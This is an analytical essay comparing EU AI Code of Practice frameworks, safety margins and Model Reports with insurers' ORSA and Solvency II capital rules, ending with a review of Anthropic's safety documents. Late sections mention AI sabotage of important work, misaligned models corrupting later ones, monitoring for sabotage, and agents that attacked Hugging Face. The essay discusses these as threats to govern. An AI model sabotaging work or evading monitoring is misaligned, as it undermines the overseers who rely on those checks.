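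*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds of this sort from *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Its examples of the latter come from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The SCR is closer to these limits than to a developer's tiers because it is also based on a stated probability of a bad outcome.

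Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to base decisions mainly on them. They recommend that a company decide how much risk is too much, use this to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those. This seems sensible, since it is much easier to measure whether a model solves a hacking challenge than how many extra attacks it will cause.

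Capability thresholds can only limit risk in combination with mitigations. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) links how much risk a developer will tolerate, the capability level at which it must act, and how well its mitigations must then work, so that choosing any two determines the third. For example, if a developer will tolerate very little risk from a model that is good at hacking, its safeguards must block nearly every dangerous request. Campos and colleagues found that no developer explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate, so outsiders could not tell whether a given safeguard was strong enough.

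As well as tiers, the Code requires a developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk (Measure 3.4). The developer can use numbers but does not have to. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a matrix with percentage ranges and damage in euros.

The Code requires the developer to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards, and changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. If the developer could not find a qualified outside evaluator, it must also account for the extra uncertainty in this decision. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it.

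### A model close to the next tier

Imagine a developer that tests its models on a large set of hacking challenges. A model reaches the next cyber tier if it solves 60% of them. The developer sets a margin of 12 percentage points: 3 for chance variation in the results, 4 in case the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, and 5 for later improvements. It therefore treats a model as having reached the tier once it scores above 48%.

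The model scores 44%, so the developer does not need the mitigations for the next tier. The developer then gives the model better tools for writing and running programs, and the score rises to 52%.

| Percentage of challenges solved | Before the new tools | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 44 | 52 |
| Tier boundary | 60 | 60 |
| Score at which the developer acts | 48 | 48 |
| Distance below the boundary | 16 | 8 |
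| Distance below or above the action score | 4 below | 4 above |

The model is still below the boundary, much as the insurer was still above its SCR, but the margin is smaller. Before the developer offers the new tools to customers, it has to put the next tier's mitigations in place, perhaps by checking the identity of anyone who wants to use the model for security work. It then has to assess the risk again.

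In the updated Model Report, the developer would give the new score, the reasons for the 12-point margin, the added mitigations and its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It might estimate that a serious attack with the model's help is "unlikely" but that the impact would be "high". The developer does not have to link these estimates to the score of 52% by calculation, so an expert at the AI Office would have to judge whether they are consistent with it.

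The outcome also depends on how the developer combines the parts of the margin. Instead of adding them, it could treat them as independent errors and take the square root of the sum of their squares, √(3² + 4² + 5²), which is about 7 points. It would then act only above about 53%, and the same model would need no new mitigations. Addition seems more appropriate here because weak testing and later improvements both make the score understate the model's capability, so they will not cancel out. But the Code does not rule out either method, so a developer should explain which one it used when it describes its margins in the Model Report.

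### Is a safety margin like capital?

The two examples are similar enough to suggest that a safety margin is to a model what capital is to an insurer. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. An insurer does not know what it will lose next year, and a developer does not know exactly how dangerous its model is.
2. Both should therefore leave room for error. The insurer holds more capital than it expects to need, and the developer acts before its model reaches a tier boundary.
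3. The more uncertain they are, the more room they should leave.
4. If they use up some of that room, they should do something about it before it is gone.
5. The AI Office can therefore judge a developer's margin in much the same way as a supervisor judges an insurer's capital.

The argument holds except for its last step. Supervisors can use capital to judge an insurer because an insurer can add up the amounts it needs for different risks, use the money to pay for losses, and calculate its requirement to a common standard. A safety margin, at least as the Code defines it, has none of these properties.

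#### Adding margins across risks

The standard formula divides an insurer's risks into modules, such as market risk and non-life underwriting risk. Under Article 104 of the directive, as reproduced by Better Regulation, the capital requirement for each module uses the same 99.5% confidence level and one-year period, and correlation coefficients determine how the modules combine. If an insurer needs €60 million for market risk and €70 million for underwriting risk, with a correlation of 0.25, the formula from the cyber insurance example gives a total of about €103 million. This is less than the sum of €130 million because money set aside for a fall in share prices can pay storm claims in a year when share prices don't fall.

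A developer might have a margin of 12 points on its hacking test and 6 points on a test of biological knowledge. The sum of 18 is meaningless, because a point on one test does not represent the same amount of danger as a point on the other. The developer also cannot use spare margin on one test to cover a shortfall on the other, because being bad at hacking does not make a model safer in the hands of someone who wants to make a pathogen.

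The developer must still decide whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. It could add up the risks by giving each a probability and an amount of damage in euros. If one kind of disaster had a 0.1% chance per year of causing €5 billion of damage, and another a 0.01% chance of causing €200 billion, the expected damage would be €5 million plus €20 million, or €25 million a year. But nobody can estimate such probabilities well, and the expected damage is a poor guide to how bad the worst case would be.

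*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why the estimates are so difficult. A simple insurance model of catastrophes requires their frequency and the likely size of the losses from each one. An insurer can learn a lot about storms from past claims, but many of the possible disasters from advanced AI have never happened, and analysts cannot assign probabilities to some of them because nobody has thought of them yet.

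Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Similarly, a US government programme on terrorism insurance asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Developers already have to write risk scenarios under Measure 2.2 of the Code, so they could give these to underwriters. This might allow more of the risk to be expressed in euros, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method would not remove the deepest uncertainty.

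#### Paying for harm

If the storm in the insurer's example happens, the insurer can use its capital to pay claims. Policyholders still suffer the damage to their homes, but they get the money they were promised. Capital reduces the chance that the insurer will fail to pay, but not the chance of the storm.

A safety margin, like the extra strength engineers build into a bridge, makes a failure less likely but does not pay for the damage if one happens. If the developer's model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the 12-point margin cannot restore the computers or compensate the patients.

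The closest equivalent to the margin in insurance is probably the gap between an insurer's actual exposure and its risk tolerance limit. An insurer with a storm limit of €50 million might stop selling new policies in coastal towns when its possible loss reaches €45 million, because its estimate could be too low. A developer's closest equivalent to capital would be money or insurance to compensate victims. The Code does not require a developer to have either, or to report whether it does. No company could hold enough money to compensate the victims of some of the worst harms, such as a large epidemic.

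#### Comparing companies

A supervisor can compare an insurer whose own funds are 150% of its SCR with one at 107%, because the law sets the same target for both requirements. This is broadly true even if one insurer uses an internal model. According to EIOPA's *Calibration standards*, the rulebook page for Article 122, an insurer's model may use a different period or risk measure, but only if the insurer can use the results to calculate an SCR that protects policyholders equally well.

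Two developers' margins have no such common target. One might have a margin of 12 points on its own hacking challenges, while the other has a margin of three hours on a test of how long a task its model can complete. The AI Office could not tell from these figures which developer was more cautious. Even if both had a 12-point margin on the same test, one developer's boundary might be at 60% and the other's at 80%. The comparison would be fair only if the developers also agreed on the tiers and on how to run the test.

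Insurers' own estimates of their overall solvency needs are also hard to compare, because each insurer chooses its own confidence level, period and valuation method. An estimate of €125 million at one company may be more cautious than one of €140 million at a similar company. A developer's acceptance criteria are therefore closer to an insurer's overall solvency needs and risk tolerance limits than to its SCR.

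### Judgement in the ORSA

A defender of the comparison could reply that it should be made with the ORSA instead of the SCR. The SCR is a precise number with a common standard, but the ORSA is much less precise. It has to cover risks that the insurer cannot quantify, such as damage to its reputation, and EIOPA accepts that parts of the assessment may be "more or less judgemental". An insurer may write that its reputational risk is moderate and that it has trained a team to deal with a scandal, much as a developer may call a risk "moderate" and describe its safeguards.

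This reply is largely right about individual risks. An insurer that deals with a risk by means other than capital must show, as a developer must, that its measures suit the risk and would work under pressure. EIOPA expects an insurer that relies on its systems and controls to consider how effective they would be under stress, and a developer must test its safeguards against people who are trying to defeat them.

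The Code is stricter than the ORSA in requiring a developer's tiers to be measurable, so the developer cannot rely on judgement alone to decide whether a model has reached one. An insurer has no such duty for its reputational risk and might never say at what point a moderate risk would become a high one.

However, an insurer cannot use judgement for everything. Guideline 7 requires it to quantify its capital needs, and it must compare the result with its SCR and own funds. If it misjudges its reputational risk, it may be able to use capital held for other risks. A developer may have only qualitative estimates of harm for all its systemic risks, in which case it cannot use the margins for some risks to cover an error in its judgement of another.

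The reply therefore shows that the ORSA and the Model Report reason similarly about risks that are hard to measure. It does not show that a margin can replace capital, because only the ORSA combines that reasoning with an amount of money.

### Checking the official formula

In the third part of the ORSA, an insurer checks the regulator's calculation against its own risks. Under Guideline 12, it first has to understand the assumptions behind the SCR. EIOPA has published the standard formula's assumptions on its website. The insurer then looks for risks that the formula leaves out, underestimates or overestimates. As part of this, it ranks its risks and tests how much the SCR changes if, for example, its reinsurance changes.

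An insurer needs the formula's published assumptions to tell whether its own risks differ from them. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Within the Solvency II Framework*, a policy letter from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, argues that EIOPA should go further and define a "standard insurer". This would translate the formula's assumptions about probabilities into characteristics that a company could observe directly. An insurer could then compare, for example, the geographical spread of its policies with the standard insurer's, instead of comparing two probability distributions.

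If the insurer finds a significant deviation, it has several options. Suppose it insures too many houses on one stretch of coast, and the formula requires €40 million for storms while its own analysis suggests €50 million. It could spread its business more widely so that the formula fits, or insure fewer houses. It could also apply to use its own parameters in the formula where the law allows this, or develop an internal model for some or all of its risks.

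A developer cannot do any of this for systemic risk, because there is no official formula to check. The closest equivalent is the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations for presuming systemic risk. A developer may believe the presumption is wrong for its model, and the experts who wrote the Code wanted a quick and reliable way to contest it. But the threshold only helps decide which models the rules cover, and does not show how strong a developer's safeguards should be. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard computing power as a first filter and not as a way to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

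The Framework assessment does not fill the gap either, because the developer is reviewing a method it wrote itself. If the developer has misunderstood how a model could cause harm, the misunderstanding may affect both the method and the review. An insurer can make the same kind of mistake in its own estimate of a risk, but it can compare that estimate with the result of a regulator's formula, and a large difference is a reason to find out which is wrong.

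The AI Office could publish standard tests, tier boundaries and the assumptions behind them, so that each developer's risks could be checked against those assumptions. For instance, it might assume that a typical attacker has €10,000 and no special training. A developer whose customers included skilled security teams would then have to explain how its risks differed. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both argue that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

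Developers might treat an official standard as sufficient and stop thinking about what it missed. Insurers could do the same under Solvency II, so EIOPA warns them not to rely on the legal requirement alone, and the check under Guideline 12 is meant to stop them from doing so. If the AI Office adopts a standard calculation, it should probably introduce a similar check at the same time.

### What a bad result changes

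In the insurer's example, own funds after the stress were €118 million and the company thought it needed €137 million. If the stress really happened, the legal requirement, the SCR, would still be €110 million, because the ORSA does not set it. Article 45(7), in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, allows adjustments to the SCR only under certain other articles. One of these, Article 37, lets a supervisor impose a capital add-on in exceptional cases. The supervisor would have to meet that article's conditions and could not simply adopt the insurer's €137 million figure.

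The ORSA is still supposed to influence what the insurer does. Article 45(4) makes it an integral part of the business strategy, and Guideline 13 requires the insurer to use the results in its capital management, business planning and product design. As in the earlier example of cyber insurance, the board should consider any major decision through the ORSA before making it, and has to ask whether the effects on the company's risks and capital are "desirable, affordable and feasible".

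But a board can answer that question badly and still go ahead. Article 45 would not directly forbid the insurer in the example from starting to sell flood insurance while it was €19 million short of its own estimate, as long as it still met the legal requirements. The supervisor would learn of the shortage from the ORSA report and could ask difficult questions about it.

Developers face a stricter rule under Measure 4.2. A developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model, or not releasing it. In the hacking example, the developer must act on the 4 points above its action score before it proceeds, not just discuss them at the next board meeting.

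However, the developer itself chose the limits to which this strict rule applies. If the model scored 52% and the new mitigations were expensive, the developer might be tempted to move the tier boundary from 60% to 65%. That would raise the action score to 53%, and the model could go ahead without the mitigations. The developer would have to justify the new boundary in its Framework and record the change in the changelog, so the AI Office could see it, but it might still be hard to show that the new boundary was wrong.

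Insurers can also change their own limits. If a board lowered its minimum from 130% to 105% of the SCR, own funds of 107% would be enough. EIOPA lists a major change to risk tolerance limits as an example of an event that calls for an extra ORSA, so the supervisor would learn of this change too. The difference is that the insurer cannot change the SCR. If its own funds fell to €105 million while the SCR was €110 million, the company would not be compliant, whatever limits the board set.

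The stricter consequences of a developer's assessment may also make the developer less honest. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies a reason to understate risk. The same is likely true of any test that decides whether a company can release a product worth billions. Article 45(7) reduces this incentive for insurers, because an insurer that reports needing €137 million does not automatically have to hold that amount. Some incentive remains, since a worrying ORSA report could lead a supervisor to look more closely or consider a capital add-on.

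As a result, an ORSA report may contain bad news about a company that is still operating normally. A Model Report that accompanies a release always has a favourable conclusion, because Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify why the risks are acceptable and Measure 4.2 does not allow it to proceed if they are not. The AI Office may never see a report on a model that the developer decided not to release. It should therefore focus less on the conclusion than on how narrowly the model met the acceptance criteria, how the developer chose the margin, and whether the tier boundaries have changed since the last report.

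## What experience with the ORSA shows about written self-assessment

In one review, supervisors found that most EU insurers had made good progress with their ORSA policies and processes by the end of 2016, a year after Solvency II took effect. They also found that most boards' strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA results. Later evidence is patchier, but in one encouraging case insurers improved their analysis of climate risk after EIOPA explained its expectations in more detail.

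### What supervisors found in the first year

EIOPA's (2017) review of first experiences with the ORSA drew on observations from 31 national supervisors, covering every country then in the EU as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. EIOPA did not sample insurers or state how many reports the supervisors had read, and it described the frequency of most problems with words such as "some" and "many". The review is therefore good evidence of what kinds of problem existed, but weaker evidence of how common each one was. EIOPA also pooled the observations, so readers cannot tell how many countries had a given problem.

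EIOPA wrote little about the ORSA policy. Small insurers had more trouble than others in producing an appropriate policy and finding suitable data. EIOPA did not report whether insurers' policies merely repeated the law or their ORSA reports followed their own policies. The nearest evidence is in EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a presentation to actuaries in Dublin. It mentions a December 2017 statement in which EIOPA told insurers to do more than repeat laws and regulations when they describe the ORSA in their public solvency reports. Presumably some insurers had only been repeating them. An insurer that copies the law into a public report may well copy it into an internal policy too, but EIOPA's statement did not concern the policy.

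EIOPA found that the assessments insurers reported did not always include all potential risks, and that many did not connect the risks with the insurer's business model or managers' plans. It wanted insurers to look more closely at operational, emerging and cyber risks, and encouraged them to use risk categories that suited their own business instead of only the directive's standard ones.

When a parent company designed one ORSA process for the whole group, its subsidiaries' reports did not always reflect material local risks. For instance, a subsidiary that insures crops might have to fill in a template designed for life insurance that has no place to report drought risk.

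Some insurers left out one of the three legally required parts of the ORSA, the assessment of whether their risks deviate from the assumptions behind the SCR. EIOPA regards the standard formula as a model of a hypothetical average insurer, so it expects every real insurer to deviate from it at least a little. Some insurers also relied too heavily on the formula when they estimated their overall solvency needs. This defeats much of the purpose of a separate estimate, because reusing the formula gives much the same result and does not show what the formula misses.

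The stress tests also needed improvement. EIOPA wanted tests that matched the insurer's own risks, were severe enough, included several major events happening at once and assumed only realistic responses by managers. Suppose an insurer's own funds exceed its SCR by €40 million. It would pass separate tests for a storm loss of €25 million and a market loss of €30 million. If both happened in the same year, it would lose €55 million and its own funds would fall below its SCR, even if the SCR did not rise.

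The most serious finding is probably that board members did not seem fully involved. They therefore did not challenge crucial parts of the process, which affected the risk assessment and the choice of methods and stress tests. EIOPA concluded that insurers were not yet meeting the requirement to use the ORSA in their decisions, but did not explain how supervisors had established this. It is hard to establish from documents, because a board can take an ORSA seriously without saying so in its minutes, or cite it to support a decision it has already made.

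### What insurers heard back

Insurers can correct such weaknesses more easily if someone points them out. By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 supervisors had given individual feedback to insurers, and 20 had given public feedback to the whole sector. Eighteen had given both kinds, and six had given no feedback. The individual feedback ranged from a telephone call with the person responsible for the ORSA to a written reply or a meeting with the board. EIOPA expected the companies under the closest supervision to get the most detailed comments.

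At the Dublin presentation in June 2018, EIOPA told the actuaries that "it's the process that counts, not the end report". It considered the outcome of an ORSA to include the evaluations and the resulting actions as well as the document. It also advised insurers to allow enough time and to expect a good ORSA to take several attempts.

This was sensible advice for insurers, but it makes the supervisor's job harder. A supervisor receives the report routinely but has to visit the company, interview people or request more documents to find out about the process. A poor process could still produce a well-written report, particularly if a consultant drafted it, and a board that had argued over the results for weeks could produce a clumsy one.

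### Is the ORSA a compliance exercise?

*Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation* (Hausruckinger and Hanika 2026, Journal of Insurance Regulation) both praises and criticizes the ORSA. The study compares how the EU and the U.S. deal with *emerging risks*, which are new or changing risks with a high degree of uncertainty, and examines documents from the review of Solvency II between 2019 and 2025.

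They call the ORSA a key tool for emerging risks because capital formulas rely on historical data and take a long time to amend. Cyber risk is one of their examples. As of 2025, neither the US capital formulas nor the Solvency II standard formula had a separate module for it, and earlier research found that the formulas tend to underestimate it. An insurer can include cyber risk in its next ORSA without waiting for a change in the law.

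However, Hausruckinger and Hanika write that some insurers may treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise. They base this on EIOPA's 2017 review and a 2015 survey by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a US-based professional body, and did not collect their own evidence. Insurers in the survey most often gave regulatory compliance as their reason for performing an ORSA. Some 77% of the companies said it had led to minor or no changes in how they assessed whether they had enough capital, and 84% reported little or no effect on how they allocated capital internally.

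These percentages are hard to interpret. An insurer that already managed its capital well would have had little reason to change anything. The survey also took place before Solvency II applied, so it cannot show what EU insurers have done with their ORSAs since. The US rules, which took effect in 2015, focus more on process and governance than Solvency II does and are less closely tied to capital requirements. EIOPA's review is better evidence about Europe, but it contains no percentages. Hausruckinger and Hanika's "may" is about as cautious as this evidence warrants.

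Insurers were more positive in a 2016 survey of 80 Spanish companies, which the two authors also cite. Of the respondents, 71.8% saw great value in the ORSA for supporting risk culture and decision-making. On average, they rated their agreement that it captured all significant risks, including those that cannot be quantified, at 4.58 out of 5.

Yet in the same year supervisors across Europe noticed that insurers left risks out. Spanish insurers may have been better than most, but a company is badly placed to judge whether its list of risks is complete, because it would presumably have added any risk it noticed was missing. The supervisors' view therefore deserves more weight on this question. The insurers know more than anyone about whether the ORSA helps managers make decisions, although they may have wanted to justify the money they had spent on it.

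Hausruckinger and Hanika also discuss why a company might neglect such work. Preparing for a rare and distant disaster costs money now, and outsiders cannot easily verify how well the company has prepared. Managers under pressure to produce good results this year may therefore spend too little on it. They may also ignore the losses their company's failure would cause others. A duty to write an assessment does not remove these incentives, since a manager can satisfy the duty with a cheap assessment.

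### Climate scenarios before and after guidance

In 2022, EIOPA found that only a small minority of insurers used scenarios to assess climate risk in their ORSAs. It then published practical guidance on how an insurer could work out whether climate change was material to its business. In 2024, EIOPA found that insurers had significantly improved the use, quality and scope of their climate scenarios. Hausruckinger and Hanika, who report both findings, take this as evidence that more detailed guidance can help.

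The guidance was probably not the only cause. Climate change was already on the agenda of the Solvency II review, so insurers could see that firmer rules were likely. EIOPA also had no comparison group of insurers without the guidance. Still, this is the best available evidence that supervisors can improve a weak part of the ORSA. EIOPA identified a specific gap, explained how to fill it and checked whether insurers had done so.

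### How much guidance an "own" assessment needs

Insurers had warned EIOPA that detailed guidance would turn an assessment meant to be their own into a compliance exercise. EIOPA shared some of this concern. Insurance Journal (2012) reported its view that insurers should develop ORSA processes to fit their own organisation, with "appropriate and adequate techniques". But EIOPA maintained that the method had to suit the purpose of the assessment.

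EIOPA had left insurers free to choose their own methods and risk categories, but the 2016 findings show that some still fell back on the standard formula and the directive's list. This suggests that freedom alone is not enough. Their choice is understandable, since a standard method is cheaper and easier to defend if a supervisor objects. The insurers' warning also has some merit, because if EIOPA had prescribed five particular stress tests, many companies would probably have run only those five. The climate guidance avoided much of this danger by helping insurers judge for themselves whether a risk mattered to them.

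On 15 April 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed to shorten the ORSA guidelines and 12 other sets. It aimed to cut the length of its guidelines by at least 25% where possible, and it had already cut most of the nine sets it shortened earlier by well over that. EIOPA also considered adding or amending guidelines but found no major gaps that needed immediate attention. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), the shortening is not meant to reduce what supervisors expect.

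The revised guidelines are due to apply from 30 January 2027, but it is still unclear which ORSA guidelines will be kept. XBRL International's *EIOPA completes Solvency II Review mandate* (2026) describes the package that EIOPA finalised in July, which did not include the ORSA guidelines. EU RegCORE's *EIOPA’s 2027 Supervisory Reset* (2026) notes that on 28 September EIOPA published an update on its simplification work.

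EIOPA gives redundancy and established practice as its two reasons for deleting guidelines. In its reply, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the industry federation Insurance Europe accepts the removal of repetition but doubts that this will save insurers much work, because the underlying duties remain. It is more worried about losing guidance that EIOPA considers well known, since small and new insurers may still need the explanation. Insurers might also have to spend money revising internal documents that they wrote to fit the old guidelines.

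The annual frequency in Guideline 14 now repeats the amended directive, but the law does not contain Guideline 4's list of what belongs in an ORSA policy. If EIOPA deleted the list because everyone knows it, an established insurer could keep using its existing policy, but a new insurer would have to learn the contents from its supervisor, a consultant or a competitor's former employee. Small insurers found the policy difficult in 2016 even though they had the list.

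Insurance Europe asks EIOPA to preserve clarity about how the ORSA fits into strategic decisions and risk management, which is close to where EIOPA found insurers weakest in 2017. The request is largely consistent with the industry's old complaint about too much guidance, because a company that has built its procedures around a text has good reason to want to keep it.

The Actuarial Association of Europe warns in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that consistent practice may depend on the guidelines. It says good supervisory practice could erode once the text is gone, as staff leave and their successors never learn the reasons for it. The association was speaking generally and did not comment specifically on the ORSA guidelines. It did warn that deleting guidelines on how insurers document their reinsurance could make that documentation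 less consistent. The same could happen to ORSA policies.

The association's argument is plausible but hard to test in advance. Whether or not the association was right, practice would look sound for the first few years after a guideline was deleted, because people who knew the guideline would still be at work. EIOPA could test the argument by comparing a set of ORSA policies from 2027 with a set from, say, 2032, but it would have to plan the comparison now to have a fair baseline.

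### Lessons for Frameworks and Model Reports

AI developers face the same temptation as insurers to produce an adequate document and leave the decision unchanged. Under the Code, a developer cannot proceed with a model unless it has found the risks acceptable, so it cannot openly ignore its assessment as an insurer's board might. But it could choose a release date first and then write a Model Report to justify it. The AI Office could look for signs of this by asking whether each assessment led the developer to change anything, such as by delaying a release, withholding a tool or adding a safeguard. If five assessments in a row changed nothing, the developer may have been careful from the start, but the AI Office would have good reason to ask further questions.

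Some ORSA reports had missing sections, which suggests that the AI Office should check Model Reports for completeness before it studies the arguments. Such a check takes little effort and would have revealed the insurers' omission. Insurers left out their assessment of whether a general method suits their own risks. A developer does this in its Framework assessment, which the AI Office does not routinely receive, so checking Model Reports would not reveal the closest equivalent omission by a developer.

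Developers are also likely to rely on standard lists, as insurers did. The Code names four systemic risks that every developer must assess, and requires developers to look for others. A busy safety team might assess the four thoroughly and cover the others in only a paragraph. Text reused from one Model Report to the next could cause the same problem as a parent company's ORSA template. If a developer has mostly released coding models, its usual report may leave out important risks of a model designed to hold long emotional conversations.

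EIOPA's advice on combining stresses applies to safeguards too. A developer might test its filter assuming that staff are monitoring for misuse, and test the monitoring assuming that the filter works. Neither test would show what happens if an attacker gets past the filter while the monitoring is down.

Feedback to AI developers will have to work differently. A national supervisor with many insurers can publish a list of common weaknesses without embarrassing any one of them. The AI Office deals with far fewer companies, so readers could often guess which one a criticism referred to. But the small number should also make it much easier to give every developer detailed comments in private.

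EIOPA could be patient with early ORSAs, and supervisors could let insurers improve them over several years, because the SCR protected policyholders in the meantime. AI regulation has no separate legal minimum to limit the danger if a Model Report is poor, and a developer's first report for a model is due by the time it releases that model. The AI Office therefore has less reason to tolerate a weak first attempt, particularly for a developer's most capable model.

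Insurance supervisors can also respond to poor governance by raising a company's capital requirement. Hausruckinger and Hanika note that in 2023 the German supervisor required the life insurer Signal Iduna to hold a capital add-on because of deficiencies in its cyber and IT security. The company could stay in business while holding more capital. The AI Office can demand corrective steps or impose fines, but AI developers have no capital requirement that it could raise while they fix a problem.

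The actuaries' concern about guidance applies only partly to AI. Much of it is about national supervisors diverging, which is less of a danger when a single AI Office receives all the Frameworks and Model Reports. But one office can also lose experienced staff, perhaps to the developers it oversees. Written guidance would help their successors if the AI Office recorded its reasons. Methods for testing models change quickly, and successors would need to know which advice was out of date.

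The approach that worked for climate scenarios seems the easiest to copy. If the AI Office found that most developers gave poor reasons for their safety margins, it could publish guidance on that one subject, with worked examples, and then check whether the reasons improved. EIOPA waited about two years before checking again, but the AI Office could often check much sooner, because developers normally have to update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

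## How developers' own documents fit the pair

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety policies before the Code existed, and their documents do not divide neatly into a Framework and a Model Report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every few months that covers all its public models together. This is the closest match to an ORSA report, though the Code does not ask for it. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models are closer to Model Reports.

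### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Four smaller revisions followed, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has applied since 8 July.

Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and one for help with new ones. The other two concern AI systems that might sabotage important work and AI systems that could take over research or greatly speed it up. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

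Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy went further, committing the company to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but said its final verdict would depend on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

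This change makes the policy less like a Framework and more like part of the ORSA. Under the Code, a developer can go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Under the new policy, Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It promises to delay development where necessary if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, but makes no such promise otherwise. An insurer whose ORSA shows a shortfall against its own estimate of its needs can similarly report the shortfall and carry on, but it must still meet the SCR, and Anthropic has no such requirement.

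The policy also covers much of what an ORSA policy covers. It states who drafts and approves each Risk Report, how often the reports are due and what triggers an extra analysis. But Anthropic does not justify the interval it chose, though an insurer would have to. It also says little about its tests, explaining that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

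In December 2025, Anthropic added a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic wrote it for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and "other regulatory requirements". SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework describes a tiered system for evaluating models, the mitigations, and how the company protects *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains the company's voluntary account of what it considers best practice.

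The second document is probably closer to what the AI Office receives. When Anthropic introduced it, the company said it covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description, completing the four risks that the Code requires every developer to assess. This suggests that Anthropic also had the Code in mind, although it names only the Californian law. In its statement on the Code, Anthropic had described the EU's Frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the two documents may well share much of their content.

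### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

A third standing document contains goals for better safeguards, most with a target date. For example, by January 2027 Anthropic wants its own staff to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. By then it also wants centralised records of all its critical AI development work, and it would use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. These goals are public but are not firm commitments, and Anthropic reports whether it has met them.

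According to its log of changes, Anthropic launched two ambitious security research projects by April 2026, as planned. In May, it moved the target for their first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It also decided not to set a new goal for how long it keeps user data, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

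An insurer's action plans belong in its ORSA record, which only the company and sometimes the supervisor can read. Anthropic's readers can see that a deadline has moved by four and a half months, but they have to trust Anthropic's stated reason because they cannot tell whether the general improvements were more urgent or the original project was going badly.

### What a Risk Report covers

Each Risk Report covers the risks of Anthropic's models and actions on a *coverage date*, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model available to the public on that date. It also includes internal models that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in an earlier report. At a minimum, these include any internal model that does large-scale research without human involvement.

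Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must also analyse any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If an internal model is sufficiently risky, Anthropic has 30 days to analyse it after recognising the risk. The ORSA similarly requires regular assessments and an extra one after a significant change in risk profile, but its regular assessments are less frequent.

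The report must describe the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the mitigations and how well they work. It must also assess the risk that remains for each threat and give an overall assessment. Anthropic must also review noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, decisions to use new internal models, and any Roadmap goals it missed. This review is much like the part of the Code's Framework assessment in which a developer checks whether it followed its own rules, except that Anthropic publishes its review.

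Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows the advantage of covering internal models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says it runs to 186 pages and covers two such models, Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models, and intends to use it only inside the company. The Code would not require a Model Report for Model 2 unless Anthropic placed it on the market. The Risk Report therefore fills much of this gap, which made it hard to tell which document would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

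Anthropic's August report is still narrower than an ORSA, which covers every material risk to the insurer. Its three main threat models are sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. As thezvi points out, cyberattacks are not among them. The report also doesn't cover Anthropic's finances, so it doesn't show whether the company could keep paying for its safeguards after a bad year.

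The report is also less forward-looking. An insurer projects its capital needs over the period of its business plan, whereas Anthropic's August analysis of sabotage covered only its current models, including the ways they might corrupt later ones. The policy requires Anthropic to outline how it will monitor and reduce the risks in future, but not to estimate how large they will be in, say, two years.

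### How Anthropic adds up the risk

An ORSA report includes the amount of capital the insurer thinks it needs, whereas Anthropic states its conclusions in words. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

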